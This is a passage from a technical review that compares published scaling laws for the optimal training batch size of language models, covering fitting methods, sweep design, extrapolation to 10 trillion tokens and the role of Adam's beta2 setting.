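Shuai and colleagues, at Huawei, tested the largest batches of any of these studies. They trained models of 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with batches from 1 to 32 million tokens. For each batch size they tried the original learning rate, one raised in proportion to the batch size, and one raised with its square root. They then drew contour maps of the loss against batch size and amount of data, and read off the best batch size for each amount of data, using the learning rates raised in proportion.

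Below about 10 billion tokens, the optimum rose in proportion to the data. This means that the number of steps stayed constant, somewhere between 2,500 and 6,000 depending on the run. Above that point it rose much more slowly, as

B = 3,240·D^0.264 tokens.

This is the lowest exponent among the laws based on dataset size, and there are reasons to doubt it. For 10 billion training tokens, the formula gives a batch of 1.4 million tokens, nearly five times Step Law's 0.30 million. A sweep that starts at 1 million could not have found an optimum that low. Shuai and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by a constant factor instead of designing a new schedule for each run, and the basic schedules were long enough for roughly 300 billion tokens. If they kept the original decay lengths, the learning rate was still high when they measured the loss at 100 billion tokens or earlier. Ajroldi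 and colleagues compared optima before and after the learning rate fell, and found that the smaller batch often, but not always, gave the lower final loss. Shuai and colleagues' optima may therefore be too large, particularly for small datasets.

The same study gives a second law, B = 6,420·C^0.102 tokens, for the best batch size at a fixed amount of computation, C. Shuai and colleagues derived it by dividing the best amount of data by the number of steps in the best runs. Those runs used preset batch sizes copied from GPT-3, 0.5 million tokens for the three smaller models and 1 million for the two larger ones. Over the range studied, from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs, the predicted batch size rises from 0.44 to 0.89 million tokens, so the law mostly reproduces the presets. Shuai and colleagues found that larger batches gave no better loss for the same computation, but they acknowledge that smaller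 ones might.

Their test of the fixed-data law is also weak. They trained a model of 6.8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens with batches of 0.25, 2 and 3 million tokens, the last of which is close to the optimum the law predicts. Average scores on five benchmarks were 58.8, 59.1 and 59.5. The 3-million run also had a 50% higher learning rate, and no run used a batch between 1.3 and 1.7 million tokens, where Step Law and Bergsma and colleagues' law predict the optimum. The test is evidence against very small batches but doesn't show which law is more accurate.

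Step Law rests on much more evidence. Houyi Li and colleagues trained about 3,700 models on roughly 100 trillion tokens in total. They combined the eight batch sizes in their sweep with eight peak learning rates, from about 0.0007 to 0.0078, and ended every run at the same low rate, 0.00001. The usual practice is to end at a tenth of the peak, which gives runs with high peaks a high final rate too and makes high peaks look worse than they are.

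They kept the case of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens out of the fit as a test. The batch size and learning rate from their formulas gave a loss 0.09% above the best they found by exhaustive search. Porian and colleagues' formulas came within 0.37%, and DeepSeek's within 0.93%. These results are weak evidence about batch size, though, because Porian and colleagues' law and DeepSeek's give nearly the same batch size for this model, 1.7 million and 1.9 million tokens. The difference between their losses probably comes mostly from their learning rates, which are 0.0021 and 0.0008.

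Houyi Li and colleagues also tested their formulas on other types of models and training data. They trained 16 configurations of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formulas' settings gave losses within 0.5% of the best. When the training data included more computer code or added Chinese text, the losses were within 0.25% of the best. These results show that the formulas give usable settings, but they are weaker evidence for the exponent because the loss is so flat near the optimum.

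Bergsma and colleagues tuned the weight decay for each batch size instead of the learning rate, which they set by maximal update parameterization, a rule that lowers it as a model gets wider. In a direct comparison on the 610-million-parameter model, tuning the weight decay gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes. Their law for the optimum, 0.0306·D^0.383 sequences, explains 98.4% of the variation in the best batch sizes. When they refitted it to random subsets of their results, the middle 80% of the exponents lay between 0.367 and 0.391. Step Law's exponent of 0.571 is far outside that interval, but the interval covers only the scatter within one experimental set-up. All of their runs used the same text, vocabulary, sequence length and form of learning-rate schedule, so the interval doesn't account for how the exponent might change if any of these did.

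Ajroldi and colleagues put more work into locating each optimum. For each model and dataset, they fitted a quadratic surface in batch size and learning rate to the losses, and used its minimum instead of the best point on the grid. They trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, with batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. They used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate fell over the last 20% of each run.

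They had a good reason for the extra step. When they repeated a small sweep with four random seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the data, the best batch on the grid switched between 32 and 64 sequences. Its standard deviation was 18.5 sequences, while that of the surface's minimum was 6.6. The surface also made the estimates less dependent on the spacing of the grid. Their law is

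B = 0.000099·N^0.145·D^0.460 sequences of 4,096 tokens,

or about 0.41·N^0.145·D^0.460 tokens. They left the 1.7-billion-parameter model out of the fit, and the law's forecasts for it missed the surface minima by 10% on average and the best grid points by 22%. They also mention an optimum of about 1.6 million tokens for this model at 100 billion tokens. This must be a slip or come from another calculation, since the formula gives 1.0 million.

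### The largest batch tried and the largest optimum found

A study has to try batches on both sides of an optimum to locate it, so the largest batch in a sweep is always bigger than the largest optimum, often many times bigger. The table gives both because they are easy to confuse. The studies show most of their individual optima only in plots, so the table lists the optimum that each law predicts for the largest dataset with a full sweep and, if the law depends on model size, the largest model in the fit. "Power Lines" is Bergsma and colleagues' law, named after their paper. A dash means that the later papers comparing these laws give no figure.

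| Law | Optimizer and schedule | Model sizes (N) | Dataset sizes (D), tokens | Batches swept (B), tokens | Optimum at largest D, tokens | Exponent of D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.688, on the compute-optimal path only |
| Porian, 2024 | AdamW, learning rate ending at 0.1% of its peak | – | 20 per parameter | – | – | 0.703, at 20 tokens per parameter only |
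| Shuai, 2024 | Adam, cosine | 125 million to 2.6 billion | up to 100 billion | 1 to 32 million | 2.6 million | 0.264 |
| Step Law, 2025 | AdamW, cosine | 60 million to 1.1 billion | 2 to 100 billion | 0.03 to 4.2 million | 1.1 million | 0.571 |
| Power Lines, 2025 | AdamW, linear decay to zero | 111 million to 1.7 billion | 2.2 to 140 billion | up to 16.5 million | 1.2 million | 0.383 |
| OpenEuroLLM, 2026 | AdamW, warmup-stable-decay | 48 to 983 million | 6 to 300 billion | 0.07 to 4.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.460, with N^0.145 |

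Bergsma and colleagues also trained a few models outside these ranges, including the 3.3-billion-parameter one, but with only one or two batch sizes each.

Bergsma and colleagues trained with batches of up to 8,064 sequences, or 16.5 million tokens. Bingrui Li and colleagues write that the largest batch used to test the law was under 1,000 sequences, about 2 million tokens, which is true only of the batch sizes that gave the lowest loss. But the very large batches provide little evidence about large-scale training. The run with 8,064 sequences had only 12.1 billion tokens, enough for about 730 steps, and its loss was 2.891, against 2.563 for the best batch size. It shows only that such a batch is far too large for a small dataset.

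By the table's measure, none of these studies found an optimal batch size near 8 million tokens, and their own laws predict that they wouldn't. Step Law predicts an optimum of 8 million only for a dataset of about 3.2 trillion tokens, over 30 times the largest in its sweeps. Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts the same optimum at about 21 trillion.

### Predictions for 100 billion and 10 trillion tokens

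The laws are easiest to compare at two dataset sizes, one that several of the studies reached and one that only large commercial runs reach. At 100 billion (10^11) tokens, Step Law gives a batch size of 0.58·(10^11)^0.571, or about 1.1 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues' law gives 0.0306·(10^11)^0.383, or about 500 sequences, which is 1.0 million tokens at 2,048 tokens per sequence. The other values are calculated the same way.

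| Law | Optimum for 100 billion tokens | Optimum for 10 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power Lines | 1.0 million | 6.0 million |
| OpenEuroLLM, model of 1.7 billion parameters | 1.0 million | 8.4 million |
| Shuai, fixed data | 2.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Step Law | 1.1 million | 15 million |
| DeepSeek, model of 7 billion parameters | 3.5 million | 16 million |
| DeepSeek, converted to data | 3.2 million | 76 million |
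| Porian, 20 tokens per parameter | 5.0 million | 127 million |

At 100 billion training tokens, three of the four laws fitted to data agree on the best batch size to within about 10%, despite different text, schedules and tuning. This is strong evidence that the optimum for models of around a billion parameters is near 1 million tokens. At 10 trillion training tokens, the same three laws give optima ranging from 6 to 15 million tokens because their exponents differ. A hundredfold increase in data multiplies the optimum by 5.8 with an exponent of 0.383 and by 13.9 with an exponent of 0.571.

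The 76 million tokens from the converted DeepSeek law and the 127 million from Porian and colleagues' law are the least reliable numbers in the table, because both require the model to grow about a hundredfold along with the data.

Bergsma and colleagues compared DeepSeek's original law with their own laws for the optimal and critical batch sizes, where the critical size is the one that requires 100% extra data. They found that, over a range of modern model sizes, DeepSeek's law generally gave batch sizes between the two. If their laws are right, DeepSeek's formula uses some extra data to shorten the run.

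### Whether the optimum depends on model size

If the best batch size depends only on dataset size, a law that predicts it from compute will be wrong whenever a team departs from the compute-optimal balance of model size and data. Three of the studies varied model size (N) and dataset size (D) separately, so their results can be used to test whether the best batch size depends on data alone.

Houyi Li and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of data, the best batch size was nearly constant across model sizes. They also trained eight models on 8 billion tokens each, all with about 429 million parameters but with different widths and depths. The best batch size was 262,144 tokens for six of them and 131,072 for the other two, while Step Law gives 262,000. Bergsma and colleagues found that their best batch sizes fell on a single line when plotted against dataset size D, but on several parallel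 lines when plotted against compute C, one for each model size or ratio of data to parameters. This is what one would expect if compute affected the best batch size only through the amount of data. The critical batch size behaves similarly.

Ajroldi and colleagues disagree, but only slightly. Their exponent of 0.145 for model size is small, but statistically distinguishable from zero.

The coarse spacing of the sweeps could explain why Houyi Li and colleagues found no effect of model size. From 60 million to 1.07 billion parameters, N^0.145 rises by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than one step on a grid where each batch is twice the last. The experiment with eight model shapes shows that the best grid point can move a whole step even when N and D are the same. But DeepSeek's exponent of 0.327 would raise the optimum by a factor of 2.6 over the same range, and a trend that large should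 have been visible across so many sweeps. So the evidence counts against computation as the governing variable but does not rule out a weak effect of model size.

The learning rate offers another explanation. Ajroldi and colleagues also fitted the best batch size at a fixed learning rate η and found that it grows as N^0.362·D^0.421·η^0.555, ignoring some small interaction terms. A larger model therefore needs a noticeably larger batch if the learning rate stays the same. But larger models do best with lower learning rates, which favor smaller batches, so the two effects partly cancel. In their experiments, the best learning rate varied as N^(−0.417)·D^0.086. Substituting this into the formula gives exponents of about 0.13 for model size and 0.47 for data, close to the 0.145 and 0.460 that they fitted directly.

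Houyi Li and colleagues found a very different rule for the learning rate, N^(−0.713)·D^0.307. Putting that into Ajroldi and colleagues' formula gives

- for model size, 0.362 − 0.555·0.713 ≈ −0.03
- for data, 0.421 + 0.555·0.307 ≈ 0.59

These are almost exactly Step Law's exponents, 0 and 0.571. The two studies may therefore agree about how the best batch size depends on model size, dataset size and learning rate, and differ mainly over which learning rate is best. The match could be a coincidence, because the formula comes from one set of experiments and the learning rates from another. It also doesn't explain why the best learning rates differ so much.

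Bergsma and colleagues' exponent fits this picture less well. Their learning rate did not change with the amount of data, which would leave an exponent of 0.42 for data, close to their 0.383. But it would also leave a clear dependence on model size, and they found none. They tuned the weight decay for each batch size, which may have partly substituted for tuning the learning rate.

Model size has little effect on the best batch size among small models, but the effect grows with scale. With an exponent of 0.145 on model size, the best batch size for a 70-billion-parameter model would be 1.9 times that for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. At 10 trillion training tokens, that factor would raise the OpenEuroLLM law's optimum from about 7.8 million tokens to 14.5 million, nearly the 15 million that Step Law gives for a model of any size.

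## How fitting range and method change the exponent

Some of the disagreement over the exponent comes from how each group fitted a law to its runs. Schaipp refitted the runs behind Step Law and got exponents from 0.210 to 0.738, depending on which runs the fit included and the method used to locate the best batch size.

### Why the optimum is hard to locate

Because the loss is so flat near its lowest point, several batch sizes in a sweep are nearly tied. Schaipp's factor of four, the span of batch sizes that waste at most 5% of the computation, comes from a calculation for each combination of model size N and dataset size D:

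1. Fit a smooth curve to the final losses at the different batch sizes. It consists of a constant, a term that falls as the batch grows and a term that rises.
2. Use the loss formula from the Chinchilla reanalysis to calculate how much the loss would rise if the model trained on 5% less data.
3. Find the smallest and largest batch sizes at which the curve is no more than that amount above its minimum.

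The permitted rise in loss is about 0.009 at 10 billion tokens and 0.004 at 100 billion. The span is similar in the Step Law and OpenEuroLLM runs, but with more data it narrows slightly in the Step Law runs and stays about the same in the OpenEuroLLM runs.

Most groups try batch sizes in factors of two, so at least two of the sizes they try fall inside an interval this wide, and chance can decide which one comes out best. An error of one grid step matters for the exponent because the datasets cover a limited range. Step Law's datasets run from 2 to 100 billion tokens, or 5.6 doublings. If the measured optimum were one step too high at the large end and correct at the small end, a line through those two points would give an exponent that is too high by 1/5.6, or 0.18. That is almost the whole difference between Step Law's exponent of 0.571 and Bergsma and colleagues' 0.383.

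Averaging over many sweeps reduces random errors, but not errors that shift the optima at one end of the dataset-size range in the same direction. A sweep that covers too narrow a range of batch sizes can cause such errors. For example, if the best batch size is the smallest one tested, the true optimum may be smaller still. This is most likely on small datasets, where the optimum is lowest, and overestimating it there makes the fitted slope too shallow.

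A fixed warmup can have the opposite effect and make the slope too steep, because it handicaps large batches on small datasets. The shortest runs by Houyi Li and colleagues had about 900 steps, less than half of the 2,000-step warmup, so the learning rate never reached its peak. The effect on their fit is probably slight, since a run at Step Law's optimum for 2 billion tokens takes about 17,000 steps.

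### Lingle's repeated attempts

In the blog series *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, Lucas Lingle fitted the same kind of law and at first got a very different exponent for dataset size, 0.300. Lingle trained five models of 46 million to 2.9 billion parameters, each on three amounts of data, and gave the larger models less data to keep the computation equal. He varied the batch size from 65,536 to 2.1 million tokens and the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.008, both in factors of two.

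Lingle added runs on datasets two to four times larger than the previous largest and averaged the fit over 10,000 random resamplings, but the exponents hardly changed. Lingle then discarded the old runs and trained over 1,800 new models of the same five sizes on 128 million to 1 billion tokens. Batch sizes started at 32,768 tokens, and learning rates were spaced by factors of √2 instead of 2. A least-squares fit to the 20 new optima gives an exponent of 0.56, very close to Step Law's. The new dataset sizes covered a much narrower range than those in the first attempt, so a wider range can't explain the change.

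Lingle attributes the higher exponent to the finer learning-rate grid. If the best learning rate for a batch size falls between two grid values, that batch size looks slightly worse than it is. When the losses are this close, a neighboring batch size can then appear better. As a check, Lingle removed every other learning rate from the new runs, and the exponent dropped to 0.480.

That drop is only about a third of the difference between 0.300 and 0.56. The lower limit of the first sweep probably mattered more, because seven of its 15 optima were at 65,536 tokens, the smallest batch size Lingle had tried. Fitting those 15 optima with dataset size as the only variable gives an exponent of 0.38, and leaving out the seven at that limit gives 0.51. The new sweep has the same problem to a lesser degree, with three of its 20 optima at its smallest batch size, all for datasets of 128 million tokens.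 If those three true optima were one step lower, the exponent would be 0.74.

Lingle's forecasts of the best batch size for a model with 4.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens also varied widely. The new fit gave about 2 million tokens, and interpolating between the grid points raised this to 3 million. When Lingle refitted the law with different text, a different architecture and another form of weight decay, the forecast fell to about 0.5 million. Lingle trained models of this size but varied only the learning rate, so those runs don't show which batch size is best.

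Changing the optimizer also appeared to change the exponent. Lingle found about 0.6 with AdamW and 0.4 with Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. Each fit used only 12 optima over an eightfold range of dataset sizes. If the optima scatter as much as in the 20-optimum fit, each exponent has a standard error of about 0.09, so the difference of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

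### Refitting the Step Law runs

Houyi Li and colleagues published their training logs, so Schaipp could test how much the group's fitted exponent depends on the choice of runs. Schaipp kept only the best learning rate for each combination of model size, dataset size D and batch size, which left 300 results. A power law fitted directly to the best batch size in each sweep gave 0.47·D^0.584 tokens, essentially the same as Step Law.

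Schaipp then refitted the law without the largest dataset for each model, which removed seven of the 41 sweeps, and got 6.29·D^0.468. The fits before and after this change differ little at 100 billion training tokens, where they give batch sizes of 1.2 million and 0.9 million tokens, but at 10 trillion they give 18 million and 7.6 million. Removing the seven sweeps moves Step Law's exponent more than halfway to Bergsma and colleagues' 0.383.

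The removed sweeps affect the slope so much because they lie at the end of the fitted line, where points have the most leverage. Their optima must be higher than the rest of the data would suggest, either by chance or because the slope really gets steeper, and seven sweeps are too few to tell which.

Still excluding the largest datasets, Schaipp also refitted the exponent using only a random selection of the batch sizes in each sweep. The exponent was 0.455 with three batch sizes per sweep and 0.210 with two. This drop is not surprising, because the better of two random batch sizes is often far from the optimum. Taking the minimum of a quadratic curve fitted to four batch sizes per sweep gave 0.738.

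When only one batch size remained in each sweep, it counted as the "best" whatever its loss, yet the fitted exponent was 0.514. That exponent can only reflect which batch sizes remained. A sweep design that uses larger batches for larger datasets can therefore produce a plausible exponent even when the losses contribute nothing to the fit.

### A law for the loss

Schaipp's solution is to fit a formula to the loss, so that every run contributes and not only the winner of each sweep. The formula, called the three-term law, is

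L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

where M is the batch size in tokens and K is the number of steps. The letters A, B, C, α, β and γ stand for fitted constants, so B is not the batch size here. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model, batch size and number of steps. The other terms are the extra loss from a limited model, a noisy gradient and a limited number of steps.

The best batch size follows from this formula. For a fixed dataset size, K = D/M, so the part of the loss that depends on the batch size is

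B·M^(−β) + C·D^(−γ)·M^γ.

Its first term falls as the batch grows, and its second term rises because a larger batch leaves fewer steps. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

β·B·M^(−β−1) = γ·C·D^(−γ)·M^(γ−1).

Collecting the powers of M on one side gives M^(β+γ) = (β·B/(γ·C))·D^γ, and therefore

M* = (β·B/(γ·C))^(1/(β+γ)) · D^(γ/(β+γ)).

The best batch size doesn't depend on model size because the model-size term doesn't contain M. The exponent of D is 0.5 when β and γ are equal. It is higher when γ is larger than β, which means the penalty for too few steps shrinks faster than the penalty for a noisy gradient.

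Schaipp excluded the largest datasets and fitted the law to the remaining 246 results. The averages were β = 0.139 and γ = 0.182, and the resulting optimal batch size was 0.667·D^0.566 tokens, or about 0.3 million tokens for a dataset of 10 billion. Doubling or halving that batch size raises the predicted loss by about 0.009, which agrees with the factor-of-four interval.

The table compares this method with the direct fit as Schaipp removed batch sizes. Each result counted in the table is the best one across several learning rates, and every fit excludes the largest dataset for each model.

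| Batch sizes kept per sweep | Results used | Exponent, direct fit | Optimum at 10 trillion tokens, direct fit | Exponent, three-term law | Optimum at 10 trillion tokens, three-term law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 246 | 0.468 | 7.6 million | 0.566 | 15 million |
| 3 | 102 | 0.455 | 7.1 million | 0.580 | 17 million |
| 2 | 68 | 0.210 | 1.5 million | 0.555 | 14 million |
| 1 | 34 | 0.514 | 17 million | 0.475 | 8.9 million |

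The three-term law's exponent barely changes when each sweep has only two or three batch sizes, so 28% of the runs would be enough to find it. The exponent also comes close to the full-data value when the law is fitted without the largest datasets. That suggests the direct fit's fall to 0.468 was mostly noise. This isn't independent support for Step Law, though, because both laws come from the same runs.

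The three-term law describes the loss itself much less well. Its fitted E is practically zero, which would mean a good enough model could predict text perfectly. Schaipp found that forcing E up to 0.729 did not greatly change the optimal batch size. The law also underestimates how quickly more data lowers the loss. At the best batch size for each dataset size, its data term falls as D^(−0.079), while a direct fit to the best losses gives D^(−0.336).

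The predicted losses are least accurate for the smallest and largest datasets. On average they differ from the true loss by about 0.016, nearly twice the increase in loss from a batch size that is off by a factor of two at 10 billion tokens. Schaipp therefore had to fit a separate curve to each sweep to get the 5% interval.

The law also varies more across collections of runs than the table suggests. Fitted to the OpenEuroLLM runs, it has β = 0.0705 and γ = 0.156, which implies an exponent of about 0.69. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted a quadratic surface to each sweep in runs from the same project and found an exponent of 0.460 for dataset size. Changing the method therefore changes the exponent by about 0.23, which is more than the difference between the exponents of Step Law and Bergsma and colleagues' law.

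Schaipp's separate fits for each model size suggest that 0.69 is too high. For the OpenEuroLLM models, these fits imply exponents between 0.43 and 0.55. Fitting a single set of constants to all model sizes evidently distorts the exponent for this collection. Schaipp suspects that the training set-up contributed to the distortion, because the larger models used a different value for one of Adam's internal constants.

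The separate fits to the Step Law runs imply exponents of about 0.77 for the two smallest models, with 60 and 120 million parameters, and 0.45 to 0.50 for the three largest. The exponent may therefore be larger for small models, but the fits for the two smallest each have five constants and only 13 results.

### Models below 59 million parameters

The steepest exponent so far comes from much smaller models. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, trained models of 0.25 to 2.03 million parameters on 8.4 to 537 million tokens of simple synthetic stories. Step Law's smallest model had 59 million parameters. Their main fit used 815 runs, covering 25 combinations of model size and dataset size, and gave

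B = 0.00036·D^0.931 tokens,

with a 95% interval of 0.860 to 0.994 for the exponent. As in Step Law, model size had no detectable effect.

The two laws agree at the upper end of this range. For a dataset of 537 million tokens, the best measured batch sizes were between 47,000 and 58,000 tokens, and Step Law gives 56,000. For a dataset of 8.4 million tokens, all four models did best with batches of about 1,020 tokens, while Step Law gives 5,200. The steeper slope therefore comes from very small batches on very small datasets.

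A real change in the exponent could explain this. With an exponent near 1, the best number of steps hardly depends on the amount of data, and in these experiments it stayed between about 6,000 and 16,000 while the data grew 64-fold. Step Law's batch size for the smallest dataset would leave only 1,600 steps. Models may need several thousand updates to learn much. If so, the batch size in short runs has to shrink with the data. In long enough runs, this minimum would no longer matter and the exponent could fall.

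Extended to 100 billion training tokens, the new law gives an optimal batch size of 6.3 million tokens, about six times the optimum on which Step Law, Bergsma and colleagues' law and the OpenEuroLLM law agree. The slope must therefore fall at some larger dataset size if the results apply to larger models at all, but it shows no sign of falling by 537 million training tokens.

The design of the sweeps is another possible explanation. Romanyukov and colleagues raised their batch sizes in factors of two as the dataset grew. If the batch sizes in the sweeps rise in proportion to the data, noise in picking the best batch size pulls the exponent toward 1. The exponent was 1.018 in the first 12 combinations they tried. They used the minimum of a fitted quadratic surface when it lay inside the range they had tried, and the best grid point otherwise. Eleven of the 25 optima are powers of two to within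 rounding, which suggests the surface often failed to locate a minimum.

*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) describes a related bias in measurements of how the loss falls with data. Its experiments had fewer batch sizes available at some dataset sizes than at others, and taking the lowest loss over a changing set of batch sizes biases the fitted slope. The paper therefore fits one slope to the data from all the batch sizes, with a separate constant for each batch size.

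Poor tuning of other settings is harder to assess. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random combinations of training settings on models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They needed 256 combinations per size to recover an accurate law for the loss from models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and could not estimate it reliably with 16.

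Romanyukov and colleagues used 25 to 60 runs per combination of model and data, with a single random seed. They needed fewer runs than a search over many settings because they varied only the batch size and learning rate, leaving the weight decay and Adam's constants at standard values. The learning rate alone doesn't seem to explain the steep exponent. They found that the best learning rate grows as D^0.238, and at that rate of growth, Ajroldi and colleagues' formula for the best batch size at a given learning rate predicts an exponent of only about 0.55.

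Lingle trained much larger models on similar amounts of data, which allows a rough comparison. Between about 130 and 520 million tokens, Lingle's average optimal batch size rose by a factor of 2.6, and Romanyukov and colleagues' rose by a factor of 4.2. Model size may not explain this difference, because three of Lingle's optima were at the edge of the sweep. If those were one step lower, Lingle's increase would be a factor of 4.

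The moving grid is the most worrying of these explanations because it shifts the exponent in the direction of the surprising result. Repeating the sweeps with several seeds and the same batch sizes at every dataset size would show whether the slope is still steep.

### Resampling intervals and extrapolation

Romanyukov and colleagues obtained their interval of 0.860 to 0.994 by bootstrapping. They refitted the law many times, each time to 25 combinations drawn at random from their original 25, allowing repeats. The spread of the results shows how much the exponent depends on which combinations were in the experiment. It includes some of the random error in locating each optimum, but not errors that all the combinations share, such as those from a moving grid or a badly chosen Adam constant, because these are present in every resample.

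Such an interval also depends on the power law holding outside the range of the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses synthetic runs to illustrate this for loss forecasts. The uncertainty from the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted range, and the error band is valid only if the assumed form of the law is right. In the small-model study, extrapolating from the two ends of the interval to a dataset of 100 billion tokens gives batch sizes of roughly 4 and 10 million tokens, but the larger studies found optima near 1 million.

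Lingle's fit has a similar problem. An ordinary 95% interval for its exponent runs from 0.41 to 0.71, which puts the best batch size for 100 billion training tokens at about 0.8 to 4.5 million tokens. Lingle's refit with different text and architecture gave 0.5 million, below that range. The narrow interval around Bergsma and colleagues' exponent of 0.383 likewise gives little information about batches above two million tokens, which are the ones that concern Bingrui Li and colleagues.

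Testing a law on larger runs gives better evidence than resampling the runs used to fit it. Ajroldi and colleagues consider extrapolation over about a factor of ten well supported and anything much beyond that uncertain. Their test of the batch-size law extended the model size by a factor of only 1.7 and did not extend the amount of data. A forecast for 10 trillion tokens extrapolates to 33 times their largest dataset and 100 times Step Law's.

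The flatness of the loss also limits such tests. Schaipp's two direct fits, with exponents of 0.584 and 0.468, predict batch sizes that differ by a factor of only 1.4 at 100 billion tokens. Both predictions could lie within the factor-of-four interval, so a few runs at that size could easily confirm both laws. The predictions don't differ by a factor of two until about 2 trillion tokens, 20 times the largest dataset in the Step Law sweeps.

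## Why very small batches lose, and what theory predicts for the exponent

Every fitted law for the optimal batch size assumes that some batch well above a single sequence gives the lowest loss. The simplest theory of training gives no reason to expect this. It concerns plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which subtracts η times the batch gradient from the weights, without momentum or rescaling. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, start from a standard upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient over a run. Up to constant factors, the bound is

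Δ/(η·S) + L·η·σ²/B.

Here Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, L limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, and σ² is the variance of the gradient for a single example. Replacing S with D/B gives

Δ·B/(η·D) + L·η·σ²/B.

Batch size and learning rate now appear only as the ratio η/B, so halving both leaves the bound unchanged. With the best ratio, the bound is proportional to √(Δ·L·σ²/D) for every batch size up to a limit. Smaller batches take more steps but need no more data. The limit exists because the bound holds only for η up to 1/L. The best η is proportional to B/√D, so it reaches 1/L at a batch size proportional to √D, and larger batches give a worse bound.

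Actual training runs often look different. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the smallest batches gave a slightly higher loss than medium-sized ones. Either the small batches had the wrong settings, or the optimizers used for language models differ from SGD in a way that creates a true optimal batch size. In the first case, the fitted exponents partly describe those settings, while in the second, theory might predict the exponent without extrapolating from small runs.

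### Adam's memory shrinks with the batch

Adam, which AdamW extends with weight decay, keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

Adam then moves each weight by η·m/√v. The constants β1 and β2, commonly 0.9 and 0.95, determine how quickly old gradients fade. With β2 = 0.95, the influence of an old gradient halves every 13.5 steps, which is about 7 million tokens for a batch of 0.5 million tokens but only 0.44 million for a batch of 32,768. If the batch shrinks and β2 stays the same, v averages over fewer tokens and becomes a noisier estimate of the gradient's usual size.

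Porian and colleagues ran into this problem when they swept batch size and learning rate for models of 5 to 108 million parameters. With β2 at 0.95, batches of 128 sequences or fewer did badly. Small batches improved when they added 0.99 and 0.999 to the sweep, and the best batch sizes followed a clear trend only after that change. Even then, batches smaller than the optimum gave worse losses. They noted that this contradicts the usual view that every batch below the critical size is equally good, and suggested that β2 or other settings might need more tuning.

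Tuning β2 further would probably not have removed their optimum by itself. A β2 of 0.999 has a half-life of 693 steps, which already covers 69 million tokens at a batch of 100,000 tokens. That batch is well below the optimum of about 340,000 tokens that their law gives for the 108-million-parameter model.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, proposed a rule for β2 that keeps its half-life constant in tokens, and tested it down to a batch of one sequence. When the batch changes from B to B′, β2 becomes β2^(B′/B), so a β2 of 0.95 at 512 sequences becomes 0.9999 at one sequence.

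Their main experiment trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, in sequences of 512 tokens. They tried seven batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences and, for each one, searched jointly over the learning rate, β1 and β2. Adam did best with a single sequence per batch, as did SGD, Muon and Adafactor, a version of Adam that needs less memory. The loss rose as the batch grew. For the same amount of data, Step Law gives an optimum of about 60,000 tokens, 117 times the 512 tokens that did best here. Romanyukov and colleagues left β2 at a standard value and measured optima close to Step Law's for a similar amount of data, but their models were much smaller and their text much simpler, so β2 may not account for the whole difference.

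A direct replication isolates the effect of β2 better. Xiao had trained a transformer with 19 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on C4, tuning only the learning rate, and found a U-shaped curve in which batches of 16 and 32 sequences did worse than 128 and 256. Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment with β2 rescaled by their rule and no extra tuning. The batches of 16 and 32 then matched those of 128 and 256, so the left side of the curve became flat, as SGD theory predicts.

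Zhang and colleagues provide an independent check because they chose β2 separately for each batch size. For their 302-million-parameter model, the best value fell from 0.999 at 64 sequences to 0.95 at 8,192. The half-life in tokens stayed between 14 and 57 million while the batch size grew 128-fold. The 1.2-billion-parameter model had the same best values over this range. The 151-million-parameter model did not follow the rule, since 0.99 was best at seven of its nine batch sizes. The rule may also fail for large batches, where it requires a very short memory in steps. Lowering β2 to 0.9 made the 151-million-parameter model worse at 1,024 sequences and above.

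With β2 tuned this way, training with even the smallest batches in that study wasted little data. For the 302-million-parameter model, a batch of 64 sequences contains 32,768 tokens, about a seventh of Step Law's optimum for the same dataset.

There is less evidence from larger models. Marek and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a batch of one sequence and got a lower loss than with a standard AdamW configuration at 512. Keeping the half-life constant worked better than keeping β2 constant. But they lacked the resources to tune the standard configuration. When they tuned the learning rate for both batch sizes on a 124-million-parameter model with 2.5 billion tokens, the two reached about the same loss. Neither comparison included intermediate batches, so both could have missed a shallow optimum between 1 and 512.

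These runs were also short by current standards. Marek and colleagues expect larger batches to become useful as a model approaches convergence, when the gradient shrinks but its noise doesn't. They assume that nobody would train that long, since training a larger model on less data would use the computation better. But many developers do train small models far past the point where a larger model would be the better choice.

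### What a fixed β2 does to the fitted laws

In the main sweeps, Houyi Li, Ajroldi, Bergsma and their colleagues did not adjust β2 as they changed the batch size. The optimizer's running average of squared gradients therefore covered the fewest tokens at the smallest batch sizes, so the optimal batch sizes they measured are probably too high.

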